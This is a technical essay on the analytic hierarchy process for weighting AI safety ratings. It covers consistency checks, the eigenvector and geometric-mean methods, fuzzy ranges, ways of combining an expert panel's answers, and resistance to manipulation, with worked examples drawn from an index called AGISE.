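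In the largest contradiction, the expert judged data security to be 4 times as important as service security, and service security 5 times as important as model reliability. Data security should therefore be 20 times as important as model reliability, but the expert's entry is 6. The scale stops at 9, so no permitted answer would have been consistent with the first two.

Some inconsistency is nearly unavoidable on this scale. Four items need six comparisons with 17 possible answers each, which makes about 24 million possible matrices. Only 343 of them are consistent, according to *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026). Any method of computing weights therefore has to handle inconsistent answers.

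### Two ways to compute the weights

The simpler method uses the geometric mean of each row. The analyst multiplies the n numbers in a row, takes the n-th root, and divides by the total for all rows:

wᵢ = (aᵢ₁ × aᵢ₂ × … × aᵢₙ)^(1/n) / (sum of the same quantity over all rows)

For AGISE, the steps are:

| | Product of the row | Fourth root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 21 | 2.141 | 0.3949 |
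| Model reliability | 1/210 | 0.263 | 0.0485 |
| Service security | 5/12 | 0.803 | 0.1482 |
| Data security and privacy | 24 | 2.213 | 0.4084 |

These match the published weights. The method averages the contradictory answers. The weights of network and service security have a ratio of 2.66, the geometric mean of 3, 3, 1.4 and 4. The direct answer, 3, counts twice, and the two indirect estimates, 1.4 and 4, count once each.

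Multiplying the weights at each level gives each indicator's share of the whole rating. Storage security gets 19.7% and jailbreaking 18.5%. The six indicators under model reliability share less than 5%, and robustness gets about 1%. This would probably surprise someone who thinks of AI safety mainly as reliable behaviour. Reliability's low share comes from a single row of three answers in the top matrix.

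Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector. If the answers are consistent, each aᵢⱼ equals wᵢ/wⱼ, so aᵢⱼwⱼ equals wᵢ. Multiplying every entry in row i by the weight of its column and adding up the n results therefore gives n times wᵢ. In matrix notation, Aw = nw. When the answers contradict each other, no set of weights satisfies this equation exactly. Saaty replaces n with a slightly larger number, λmax, and looks for the positive weights that satisfy:

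Aw = λmax w

A computer can find these weights by starting with equal weights, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling the results to add up to 1, and repeating the last two steps until the weights stop changing. For AGISE this gives 0.387, 0.049, 0.152 and 0.412, all within 0.01 of the weights from the geometric means.

The two methods always agree when the matrix is consistent or has only three items. With four or more items and some inconsistency, they can differ. Saaty (2001) argues in *Decision-Making with the AHP* that the principal eigenvector is then the necessary choice. Part of the reasoning, which Saaty and Tran (2007) explain in *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, is that an expert's matrix is a consistent one with small errors added. These errors move λmax only slightly away from n, so it makes sense to solve the same equation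 as in the consistent case. But this shows only that the eigenvector is a reasonable choice, since row geometric means also give the right weights for a consistent matrix and change only slightly when the errors are small.

The case against the eigenvector is stronger. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, collect five weaknesses that row geometric means do not have. One is that the result can depend on whether the analyst enters how much more or how much less important each item is. In one of their examples with five items, the eigenvector gives the second item a weight of 0.390 and the first 0.366. If the analyst instead enters the reciprocals of the same answers and then inverts the result, the first item leads by 0.406 to 0.364. Row geometric means put the first item ahead by 0.387 to 0.373 in both cases. This matrix's inconsistency is within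 Saaty's limit, so the usual check would not detect the problem.

Another weakness is that the eigenvector's ranking can depend on how analysts turn verbal labels into numbers, and people disagree about how to do that. Squaring every entry, so that a 2 becomes a 4 and a 3 becomes a 9, can change the eigenvector's ranking but not the ranking from row geometric means. The eigenvector can also lower an item's weight when the expert raises one of its comparisons. Sometimes another set of weights fits some of the expert's answers better than the eigenvector's weights do, and none worse. The fifth weakness only appears when analysts combine several people's answers.

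It is less clear how often these problems matter in practice. In simulations that Bozóki and Csató review, raising a comparison never worsened an item's rank when inconsistency was below twice Saaty's limit. About 10% of random matrices with four to six items produced weights that another set could beat, but experts don't answer at random. Row geometric means are still the better default because they avoid all five problems and anyone can calculate them in a spreadsheet. If the eigenvector puts two items in a different order, their weights are probably too close, or the expert's answers too contradictory, to support a firm ranking.

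### Measuring contradictions

λmax equals n when the answers are consistent and is larger when they are not. Saaty's consistency index (CI) uses the gap between the two:

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

To estimate λmax by hand, the analyst multiplies each entry in a row of the matrix by the corresponding weight, adds the products, and divides the sum by that row's weight. In a consistent matrix with four items, every result would be 4. The results for AGISE are 4.02, 4.18, 4.21 and 4.13, which average 4.14. The exact value is 4.1367, so CI = 0.1367 / 3 = 0.0456.

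This number is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. Saaty's standard is the random index (RI), the average CI of matrices filled in at random. Saaty and Tran describe the simulation. A computer picks each entry above the diagonal from the 17 values between 1/9 and 9, fills in the reciprocals, and calculates the CI. It does this 50,000 times and averages the results. The averages are 0.52 for three items, 0.89 for four, 1.11 for five and 1.25 for six. The consistency ratio is:

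CR = CI / RI

For AGISE, the published CR is 0.0456 / 0.89 = 0.0512, well below the usual limit of 0.10 for accepting a matrix.

Published values of the random index vary a little because they come from simulations. Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, use 0.884 for four items, which would raise AGISE's CR only to 0.0515. The differences matter more for three items. Obata and Shiraishi reproduce an older value of 0.58, compared with 0.52 in Saaty and Tran's table. A matrix with a CI of 0.055 has a CR of 0.095 with the older value and 0.106 with the newer one, so it passes only with the older value.

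With three items and a random index of 0.52, an expert's answer can differ from the one implied by their other two answers by a factor of about 2.6 before the matrix fails the rule. If t is the ratio between the implied answer and the actual one, then λmax = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3). For example, if the other two answers imply that A is six times as important as C but the expert answers 3, t is 2 and the CR is 0.05, which passes. If the expert answers 2, t is 3 and the CR is 0.13, which fails.

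### The limit of 0.10

According to Obata and Shiraishi, Saaty first proposed accepting a CI of up to 0.1, a limit they say had no theoretical basis. Because larger matrices tend to have larger CIs, he then introduced the random index and applied the 0.1 limit to the CR instead. This change raised the highest acceptable CI from 0.1 to 0.125 for six items and lowered it to 0.052 for three.

Saaty and Tran defend the limit by comparing corrections of different orders of magnitude. A correction as large as the original judgement would replace it, one of 1% would be too small to notice, and one of about a tenth is large enough to matter without changing what the expert meant. They add that some inconsistency is useful because people have to be able to revise their views as they learn. Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, similarly says that perfectly consistent people would be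 like robots, unable to learn anything that changed how they saw what they already knew.

This is a decent reason to set the limit around 0.1, but it can't justify accepting 0.09 and rejecting 0.11. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.15. Brunelli (2015) explains in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* that a limit of 0.1 means accepting matrices with less than 10% of the inconsistency of a random matrix. Being much more consistent than random answers is a modest achievement for a specialist, but random answers are a definite standard that everyone can reproduce.

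The CR also combines all the contradictions in one number, so it can hide a bad one among good answers. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that indices based on averages take every comparison into account but don't show the extremes. Waldemar Koczkodaj's index uses only the three items whose answers clash most. For AGISE these are data security, service security and model reliability, where two answers imply a ratio of 20 and the third is 6. The index is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70, more than twice Koczkodaj's limit of one third. The matrix therefore passes Saaty's test with half the permitted inconsistency but clearly fails Koczkodaj's. His limit lets an answer differ from the implied ratio by a factor of only 1.5, which is very strict when one step on the scale can double the answer.

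It is also unclear whether a CR of 0.1 means the same for four items as for nine. Obata and Shiraishi suggest testing an index by removing each item in turn and measuring the inconsistency of each smaller matrix. The average should equal the inconsistency of the full matrix. An index that averages the contradictions over all groups of three items passes this test. The problem is harder when experts skip questions, because fewer answers can contradict each other. Ágoston and Csató calculated separate random indices for matrices with missing answers. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) found that the pattern of missing answers matters as well as their number, and that this pattern affects how many random matrices pass, which may cast doubt on the 10% rule.

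Some evidence suggests that a lower CR doesn't lead to better decisions. Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak (2025), in *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models*, reviewed 24 recent studies of inconsistency. One of them, a simulation study by Sato and Tan, found no significant correlation between the CR and two measures of quality: how well the rankings agreed, and how well the weights fitted people's own perceptions. One simulation can't rule out a relationship, and a very high CR is still a good reason to recheck the answers. But the evidence gives analysts little reason to work hard at lowering a CR from 0.08 to 0.02.

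Bana e Costa and Vansnick raise a more basic problem about what the eigenvector's weights mean. One reasonable requirement is that when experts rate one comparison higher than another, its ratio of weights should also be higher. AGISE's experts rated network security 7 times as important as model reliability, and data security only 6 times as important. The published weights reverse this order, with ratios of 8.1 and 8.4. No other weights could have kept all the answers in order, because the 7 and the 6 put network security ahead of data security, while the comparisons with service security (3 and 4) put it behind. A reader who sees only the CR of 0.05 would not know that the experts' answers conflict on which of the two should rank higher.

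### Discard, ask again or alter

When an expert's CR is too high, the organisers can leave the expert out, ask again, or let an algorithm change the numbers.

Excluding experts is quick, and it is justified if their answers look random, as some did in the aircraft wiring workshop. But it makes a small panel smaller and can skew the result. An expert who marks every pair as equal gets a CR of exactly 0 and stays on the panel, while one with strong views uses the top of the scale, where the limit of 9 forces contradictions, and is more likely to exceed 0.10. Removing everyone above that threshold could therefore push the panel's weights towards equality, regardless of how much the experts know.

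Asking again keeps the expert involved. Saaty and Tran set out a procedure:

1. The analyst compares each answer with the ratio of the weights and finds the answer that fits worst.
2. The analyst works out a range of values that would reduce the inconsistency.
3. The expert considers whether any value in that range is plausible and may change the answer.
4. If the expert won't change it, the analyst moves on to the next worst answer.
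5. If no answer changes, the organisers postpone the decision until they understand the subject better.

In AGISE's top matrix, the comparison between service security and model reliability fits the weights worst. The judgement was 5, but the ratio of the weights is about 3.1. The matrix passes the consistency check, so nobody has to ask about this difference, but asking would be useful because model reliability has such a small weight.

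It may be better to ask experts about conflicting answers while they are filling in the questionnaire. Ágoston and Csató point out that software can warn experts as soon as an unexpected value appears, while they still remember why they chose it. But if the screen shows which values would pass, a busy expert will probably just pick one. It seems safer to show the conflicting answers side by side and ask which, if any, the expert wants to change. At this stage experts see only their own answers; they learn what other panellists think in a separate step.

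Maceika and colleagues propose using a language model to explain the contradiction to the expert in everyday words. Current models are easily good enough for this, and the explanation could help experts who don't understand what a ratio of 5 implies. But a model can also steer experts towards an answer, so the organisers should keep the original answers and a record of the conversation.

### What AGISE's algorithm changed

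The third option is to alter the numbers without asking the expert. AGISE uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that produces many variants of a solution, keeps the better ones and combines them. It treats the comparisons above the diagonal as the "genes" and searches for a set of values with a low CR. Chen and colleagues applied it to the six indicators under model reliability and lowered the CR from 0.113 to 0.031.

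The experts' original answers were inconsistent. They rated usability twice as important as robustness, robustness twice as important as failure resolution, and failure resolution 3 times as important as usability. The first two answers imply that usability is 4 times as important as failure resolution, but the last implies that it is only one-third as important, which differs by a factor of 12.

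The published weights show that the algorithm reversed one of the experts' judgements. Four indicators have the same weights relative to each other as before, while the weight of usability has risen and that of failure resolution has fallen by the same factor. Changing one answer, so that usability goes from a third as important as failure resolution to about 2.65 times as important, produces exactly this pattern and the published CR of 0.031.

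A much smaller change would have been enough. The last column of this table shows what would happen if the experts, on being asked, had lowered their answer from 3 to 2:

| | Original answers | After AGISE's correction | If 3 became 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.285 |
| Usability | 0.228 | 0.310 | 0.243 |
| Robustness | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.203 |
| Failure resolution | 0.182 | 0.124 | 0.169 |
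| Interpretability | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Property protection | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| **Consistency ratio** | **0.113** | **0.031** | **about 0.08** |

With the smaller change, access control stays in first place and failure resolution still counts as more important than usability in the direct comparison. AGISE's correction puts usability first. The last column shows that a matrix can pass the 0.10 test and still contain a circle. The original answers would have passed unchanged under the 0.15 limit that He and colleagues use.

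The correction may be right. Saaty and Tran's procedure picks out the same comparison as the worst fit, and the expert may have entered that answer the wrong way round, in which case the algorithm recovered the intended judgement. But the expert may also have meant the answer and overrated usability against robustness. Only the expert knows which happened, and the algorithm used only the numbers.

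The altered matrix therefore doesn't express anyone's judgement, because it combines the experts' other 14 answers with one that the analysts' software chose to fit them. Chen and colleagues say that their scheme determines the weights with "dynamic feedback", which suggests that someone responds to the results, but they describe no step in which experts do so. The procedure goes straight from the experts' matrix to the algorithm and then to the final scores.

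The correction raises usability's share of the total rating by only about 0.4 percentage points, because model reliability makes up less than 5% of the rating. But the same kind of reversal in the top matrix could change which type of risk has the most weight.

Other algorithms make more limited changes. The one used by He and colleagues, whose "experts" are language models, replaces only a limited number of badly fitting answers with values close to those implied by the rest. If the CR is still too high, they discard the matrix and have the model make the comparisons again, which it can do in seconds. With human experts, organisers are more tempted to let software fix the remaining inconsistencies, and the software for the health chatbot index also adjusted inconsistent answers automatically.

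Saaty and Tran object to this practice. They quote Patrick Harker, then dean of the Wharton School, who thought mathematics should be used to point out inconsistencies but "people must ultimately make the final call". An algorithm is very useful for finding which answer to ask the expert about. If the expert can't be reached, the analysts can use the original matrix and state its CR, or publish the weights before and after the correction. They should not report only the CR after the correction, because it measures how well the algorithm worked rather than how carefully the expert answered.

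### Coherent answers can be wrong

A low CR shows that an expert's answers are consistent with one another, not that the expert knows anything about AI risk. Suppose someone holds exactly the opposite views to AGISE's experts and enters the reciprocal of every answer. Model reliability then gets a weight of 0.64, network security and data security get 0.08 each, and service security gets 0.21. At least one of the two sets of weights must be badly wrong for any given purpose, but both have a CR of 0.0512, because swapping the rows and columns of a matrix doesn't change λmax.

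Making judgements more consistent can make them less accurate. Saaty, who invented the consistency ratio, and Tran give an example with a known correct answer in which improving the consistency moved the result further from the truth. They write, "Validity is the goal in decision-making, not consistency." This warning applies more strongly to AI risk, where nobody can look up the correct weights. Evidence of experts' knowledge has to come from something other than consistency, such as the reasons they give or their record on questions that have since been settled.

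A high consistency ratio (CR) can mean that an expert was tired, misread the scale or reversed an answer. It can also mean that the expert was thinking of different things in different comparisons, such as how often a failure happens in one and how bad it would be in the next. In that case, it is best to rewrite the question, because changing the numbers would only hide the confusion.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

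Fuzzy AHP is meant to represent an expert's uncertainty by replacing each answer with a range. The range is usually a triangular fuzzy number, written (l, m, u), which gives the lowest, most plausible and highest values. An answer of 3 might become (2, 3, 4), and its reciprocal would be (1/4, 1/3, 1/2). The analyst then calculates row geometric means separately for the low, middle and high values, which gives each weight a range. The last step, called defuzzification, turns each range back into a single number, often by averaging the three values.

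He and colleagues also narrow the ranges as confidence increases. For a range (l, m, u) and a confidence score γ between 0 and 1, the low value becomes l + (m − l)γ and the high value becomes u − (u − m)γ. A confidence of 0.5 narrows the range (2, 3, 4) to (2.5, 3, 3.5), and full confidence narrows it to the single number 3.

Here is what happens to AGISE's top matrix if every answer other than 1 can be one point higher or lower, and the sums of the middle values are used to rescale all three figures:

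| | Ordinary weight | Fuzzy range | Final fuzzy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 0.395 | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.392 |
| Model reliability | 0.048 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.049 |
| Service security | 0.148 | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.152 |
| Data security and privacy | 0.408 | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.407 |

The final weights hardly differ from the ordinary ones. The ranges, which defuzzification discards, are more useful. Those for network security and data security overlap almost completely, so the order between the two means little.

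Saaty and Tran argue against using fuzzy numbers at all, because judgements on the 1 to 9 scale are already fuzzy and making them fuzzier adds complexity without adding knowledge. They say nobody has established when fuzzy numbers improve a result, and they give examples with known answers in which the results got worse. They also object that the method changes every judgement at once without checking whether the expert would accept the changes.

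A single number can imply more precision than an expert has. In ordinary AHP, someone who hesitates between 3 and 5 has to choose one of them, and the matrix keeps no record of the hesitation. This is a reason to use ranges, but only ranges that come from the expert. In many fuzzy studies, including that of He and colleagues, the expert (or in their case the model) still gives a single number, which a fixed table converts to a range.

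He and colleagues ran the kind of test that Saaty and Tran asked for, comparing the methods on questions with known answers. Language models judged which of two AI responses was better in each of 620 pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark. With OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b and scores from 1 to 5, ordinary AHP chose the right response 75.48% of the time and fuzzy AHP 76.45%, a difference of about six pairs. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and scores from 1 to 10, the figures were 81.44% and 83.55%. Fuzzy AHP did at least as well as ordinary AHP in most comparisons, but on the 1 to 10 scale the strongest model did better when it scored the responses directly than when it used either method.

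These results weaken the claim that fuzzy numbers make things worse, but they don't show that the method would improve a panel's weights for AI risk. The gains are small, the judges were language models, and the task was to pick the better response. A simpler approach for a human panel would be to calculate the weights from the experts' ordinary answers, also ask for the lowest and highest plausible answers whenever they are unsure, and publish the resulting ranges alongside the weights.

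## Combining the answers of a panel

Fifteen experts who answer the same questionnaire produce fifteen comparison matrices, which analysts must combine into one set of weights for the rating. They can average the experts' answers to each comparison and calculate the weights from those averages, a method called "aggregating individual judgments" (AIJ). Or they can calculate a set of weights for each expert and average the sets, which is called "aggregating individual priorities" (AIP).

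### Why ratios need the geometric mean

Suppose one expert rates jailbreak resistance 3 times as important as data protection, and another rates it one-third as important. Their ratings differ from equal importance by the same factor in opposite directions, so a fair summary is that the two indicators matter equally. The arithmetic mean of 3 and 1/3 is 1.67, which puts jailbreak resistance ahead. But if the analyst instead records how important data protection is relative to jailbreak resistance, the answers become 1/3 and 3, and the same mean of 1.67 puts data protection ahead. The geometric mean, √(3 × 1/3), is 1 either way.

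For m experts, with aᵢⱼₖ as expert k's answer for indicators i and j, the combined answer is:

gᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼ₁ × aᵢⱼ₂ × … × aᵢⱼₘ)^(1/m)

Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe the geometric mean as the middle step in a series of multiplications. The geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, because multiplying 1 by 3 gives 3 and multiplying by 3 again gives 9. Bozóki and Csató cite a proof that, within a broad family of averages, only the geometric mean meets two conditions. The combined answer for A compared with B must be the reciprocal of the combined answer for B compared with A, and the combined answer must double when every expert's answer doubles.

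When the analysts combine weights instead, they can use either average:

- **Arithmetic:** add the experts' weights for indicator i and divide by m.
- **Geometric:** multiply the experts' weights for indicator i, take the m-th root, and divide by the total of these roots for all indicators, so that the weights add up to 1.

### When the two routes agree

If the analysts use geometric means throughout, both routes lead to the same weights. The proof only requires counting which answers go into each product:

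1. In combining judgements, the analyst takes the geometric mean of row i of the combined matrix, (gᵢ₁ × … × gᵢₙ)^(1/n). Each g is the m-th root of a product of m answers. The result is therefore the product of all mn answers about indicator i, raised to the power 1/(mn).
2. In combining weights, expert k's figure for indicator i is the n-th root of the product of that expert's n answers. Multiplying the m experts' figures and taking the m-th root gives the product of the same mn answers, raised to the same power.
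3. Scaling an expert's weights to add up to 1 divides all of them by one constant. This constant affects every indicator equally, so it disappears when the analyst rescales the final weights.

*Decision Making via AHP* (2014) derives the same result for experts with unequal influence.

If analysts use Saaty's eigenvector, combining the experts' judgements before calculating weights can produce a different ranking from calculating each expert's weights first. Bozóki and Csató count this among the eigenvector's five weaknesses. In their example, two experts compare five items, and both experts' eigenvectors put the first item ahead of the second by 23.06% to 22.43%. When the analysts combine the judgements first, the second item leads by 23.12% to 22.69%. Row geometric means give the two items equal weight in both experts' matrices and in the combined matrix. Bozóki and Csató found no research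 on how often such reversals occur.

Forman and Peniwati, whose 1998 journal version is the usual reference on this question, base the choice between combining judgements and combining weights on the kind of panel. If the members set aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, they act as one body, and the analysts should combine their judgements. This case fits a regulator's staff who have to issue one official scheme. If the members act as individuals with different values, the analysts should combine their weights. This case fits the outside reviewers of a public index, since the organisers usually want a range of views.

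If every expert answers every comparison and weights are calculated with row geometric means, combining judgements and combining weights differ only in what the organisers have at the end. Combining weights leaves a full set for each expert, so the organisers can see who disagrees with whom. Combining judgements works better when some comparisons are missing. *A Method with Feedback for Aggregation of Group Incomplete Pair-Wise Comparisons* (Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which three experts each make a single comparison among four items. If these link the first item to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth, the panel has enough information for a set of weights, although no single expert does.

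### Disagreement lowers a weight

The choice between arithmetic and geometric means can matter a good deal when the analysts combine weights. Here are three invented experts:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | **0.40** | 0.31 | **0.37** |
| Indicator 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.30** | 0.30 | **0.36** |
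| Indicator 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.30** | 0.23 | **0.27** |

All three experts gave the second indicator a weight of exactly 0.30, and none ranked it first. Combining their answers with the geometric mean raises its weight to 0.36, almost level with the first indicator.

This happens because the geometric mean of unequal numbers is always lower than their arithmetic mean, and the gap widens as the numbers spread out. The experts disagree about the first and third indicators, so those two weights fall to 0.31 and 0.23, while the second stays at 0.30. The three weights add up to 0.84. Dividing each by 0.84 to bring the total back to 1 raises the second indicator's weight to 0.36.

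The first two experts rate indicator 1 as 2 and 1.67 times as important as indicator 2, and the third rates it one-third as important. The product of these ratios is 1.11 and its cube root is 1.04, so the third expert's answer nearly cancels the other two. If the analyst averages the differences instead, indicator 1 has a clear lead of 0.1, because the first two experts put it ahead by 0.3 and 0.2 and the third puts it behind by 0.2.

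A disputed indicator therefore loses weight to one that all the experts rate about the same. In an AI rating, existential safety could lose weight to incident reporting only because experts disagree more about existential safety. Some organisers may want this effect, but they should know that it comes from their choice of average.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to weights close to zero. If the third expert gives indicator 1 a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and adds the difference to indicator 3, the arithmetic mean for indicator 1 falls from 0.40 to 0.37, but the rescaled geometric mean falls from 0.37 to 0.21. A weight of exactly zero from one expert would reduce the indicator's combined weight to zero. This risk arises mainly when experts state weights directly, for instance by dividing 100 tokens, because Saaty's scale stops at 9, which makes such extreme weights hard to produce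 from pairwise judgements.

Panels that estimate probabilities face the same choice. Saeri and colleagues, for example, report panel means, including a mean of 21.5% for the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. A mean can conceal disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and one says 60%, the arithmetic mean is 7.8% and the geometric mean is 2.8%, and a reader given only one of these figures could not tell that one expert's estimate was far higher than the rest.

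### The dispute over unanimity

If every expert prefers one option to another, the group's result should rank that option higher, a condition economists call the Pareto principle. Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, used counterexamples to show that the geometric mean method, then the most common way to combine a group's answers in AHP, can violate it. They recommended a weighted arithmetic mean, which met all their conditions except the requirement that the group's ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

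Forman and Peniwati built a simpler counterexample, with two options and three equally important criteria, in which all three people prefer the second option but their combined judgements favour the first. On the first criterion, two people judge the second option twice as good as the first, but the third person judges the first option 99 times as good. The geometric mean of these judgements favours the first option by 2.91 to 1. The second criterion is similar, with a different person as the outlier. On the third, all three people judge the second option nine times as good. If both outliers answer 99, the second option's share of the total is 0.74 based on one person's judgements and 0.53 based on each of the others'. Based on the combined judgements, its share is only 0.47.

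Forman and Peniwati do not regard this as a fault when the panel acts as one body, because the members have then given up their separate preferences, leaving no individual rankings to respect. For a panel of individuals, they would average each person's final results, and they show that either kind of mean then preserves unanimity. Van den Honert and Lootsma (1997), in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, attribute the violation to how the method models the group's decision and question whether the principle should apply. They also offer a procedure based on geometric means that satisfies all the conditions.

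Forman and Peniwati's proof is correct, but it covers only the items that the analysts average. If every expert gives indicator 1 at least as much weight as indicator 2, any average of the weights will too. The purpose of an AI rating is to compare systems, however, and there the guarantee fails. Here are the three experts' weights from the table above, applied to two invented systems:

| | System C | System D |
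|---|---|---|
| Scores on indicators 1, 2 and 3 | 70, 50, 70 | 60, 70, 60 |
| Composite with expert 1's weights | 64 | 63 |
| Composite with expert 2's weights | 64 | 63 |
| Composite with expert 3's weights | 64 | 63 |
| **Arithmetic mean of the weights** | **64** | **63** |
| **Geometric mean of the weights, rescaled** | **62.9** | **63.6** |

All three experts' weights rank C ahead of D, but the geometric mean of those weights reverses the order. D is strong on indicator 2, the one whose weight rose from 0.30 to 0.36. The reversal doesn't require an answer as extreme as 99, since no expert's weights differ by more than a factor of 6. A panel acting as one body could accept the result on Forman and Peniwati's argument, but an organiser would struggle to explain it to the company behind C.

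The arithmetic mean cannot produce such a reversal. A composite score is a weighted sum, so the composite calculated from the average weights equals the average of the composites calculated from each expert's weights. If C is ahead under every expert's weights, it is therefore also ahead under the average weights.

### Is the arithmetic mean a mistake?

Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023) argue in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (multi-criteria decision-making) that taking the arithmetic mean of experts' weights is a statistical error. Weights are shares of a fixed total, so an expert cannot raise one without lowering another. Mohammadi and colleagues hold that only the ratios between such shares carry information. They therefore take the logarithm of every ratio, average the logarithms over the experts and convert the averages back into weights.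 The result is always the geometric mean of the experts' weights, rescaled to the fixed total.

In their example with five experts and four criteria, the weights differ only modestly between the two means. The arithmetic mean gives 0.253, 0.389, 0.277 and 0.081, and the geometric mean gives 0.260, 0.405, 0.269 and 0.066. The criteria rank in the same order, but the last criterion's weight is nearly a fifth lower with the geometric mean.

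Their argument has some force when the list of indicators changes. Suppose the organisers drop indicator 3 from the three-expert example and rescale each expert's remaining weights. With the arithmetic mean, the ratio between indicators 1 and 2 falls from 1.33 to 1.06, although none of the experts has changed their mind about either. With the geometric mean, the ratio stays at 1.04. Ramanathan and Ganesh conceded this weakness of the arithmetic mean, which lets the third indicator affect how the other two compare. It matters for AI indices because they often add and remove indicators between editions.

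"Error" is too strong a word, though. Mohammadi and colleagues start from the premise that only ratios matter, and the geometric mean follows from it. Someone who wants each expert to have an equal say in the composite scores has good reason to start from a different premise, and the arithmetic mean provides that equal say. The geometric mean is the right choice for combining comparisons, which are ratios. When the weights of individual panel members go into a sum, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, unless the list of indicators changes so often that stable ratios matter more. Calculating both takes a minute in a spreadsheet, and the organisers should publish any difference in which system comes first.

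### Should some experts count for more?

So far every expert has had the same influence. To change this, the analyst gives each expert a share r, with the shares adding up to 1. For an arithmetic mean, the analyst multiplies each expert's weights by that expert's r and adds the results. For a geometric mean, the analyst raises each expert's answers or weights to the power r and multiplies the results together.

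Deciding each expert's share is difficult. Forman and Peniwati report that Saaty suggested comparing the experts themselves on factors such as expertise, experience, previous performance, effort and persuasive ability, though persuasive ability seems a poor reason to give someone more say about AI risk. But someone has to make those comparisons, and if the panel members make them, the analysts need to decide how much each member's opinion of the others should count.

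Ramanathan and Ganesh resolved this circularity by having each member rate every member. The analyst starts with equal shares, averages the ratings weighted by these shares, uses the result as the new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. Kułakowski and Szybowski (2024), in *My part is bigger than yours*, use a similar method to divide a prize among a scientific paper's co-authors. The method suits that problem because the people who did most of the work usually know best who did what.

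Forman and Peniwati object that the method assumes people are as good at judging their colleagues as they are at judging the subject. This assumption is doubtful on an AI panel, where a specialist in biological weapons may not know which of the lawyers understands data protection. A few members who rate one another highly could also dominate the result.

Evidence from past performance would be better, but it exists mainly for questions with known answers. For yes-or-no votes, the best share for an independent expert who is right with probability p is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Someone who is right 90% of the time should count about five times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. In the experiments in *Towards Group Learning* (2022), shares based on judges' impressions of the experts led to less accurate decisions than this rule did, though often only slightly.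 That is mildly encouraging for organisers who have to rely on impressions. They can't calculate p for indicator weights, because nobody has a record of the correct ones.

Tsyganok and colleagues propose weighting individual answers instead. Experts choose how detailed a scale to use for each comparison, and an answer's weight is proportional to the logarithm of the number of grades on its scale. An answer on a nine-grade scale counts twice as much as one on a three-grade scale. This lets specialists count for more on pairs they know well, but it also gives more weight to confident experts, who may be wrong.

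### Small panels and large ones

Weighting experts by competence may not be worthwhile for a large panel. Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2011), in *Significance of Expert Competence Consideration While Group Decision-Making Using AHP*, simulated panels of 3 to 200 experts comparing between three and nine items. Each simulated expert's answers differed from the true ratios by a random factor, which was below 2 in about 95% of cases. The researchers gave the experts random competence scores and calculated the group's weights with and without those scores. The largest relative difference in any weight fell below 5% at about 50 experts. The researchers concluded that competence can be ignored in groups of more than a few dozen but should be considered in small ones.

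AI panels that make pairwise comparisons often have only eight to 16 members, so they fall in the range where weighting experts by competence affects the average. The simulation doesn't show that this weighting would make the average more accurate, however. Its competence scores were unrelated to the size of an expert's errors, so it measured only how far arbitrary weights move the average.

The conclusion about large panels also depends on competence being unrelated to opinion. Suppose half the panel are the security researchers from the earlier example and half are the privacy lawyers. Counting each researcher twice then has the same effect as recruiting twice as many of them. Whether the panel has ten experts or 1,000, the average weight for jailbreak resistance rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and system A gets the better rating.

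### Protection against manipulation

An expert with a stake in the result can exaggerate. Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues (2023), in *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*, give an example in which six experts all prefer the first of four options, which leads the second by 0.37 to 0.31. A dishonest organiser then adds two experts who lobby for the second option. The second option now leads by 0.33 to 0.27, although six of the eight experts still prefer the first.

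Kułakowski and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the lobbyists' influence. One gives experts smaller shares the further their weights are from the group's average. If the closest expert counts five times as much as the most distant one, the first option regains a narrow lead, 0.327 to 0.317. The other gives smaller shares to experts who contradict themselves, on the theory that invented answers are hard to keep consistent. With this method, the first option regains the lead by 0.339 to 0.314.

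Weighting panel members by consistency reduces a lobbyist's influence only if the lobbyist answers carelessly. Anyone can pick a convenient set of weights and enter the matching ratios, which gives a perfectly consistent matrix. A pass mark doesn't solve this, since the two lobbyists in the example had consistency ratios of about 0.06 and would both have passed the usual test. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) recommends that the pass mark depend on the size of the panel. If one random matrix in 20 passes, then about two would pass on a panel of 40 people who all answered at random. The paper recommends setting the limit so that fewer than one would be expected to pass. This screens out inattentive panel members, but not lobbyists who choose their answers carefully.

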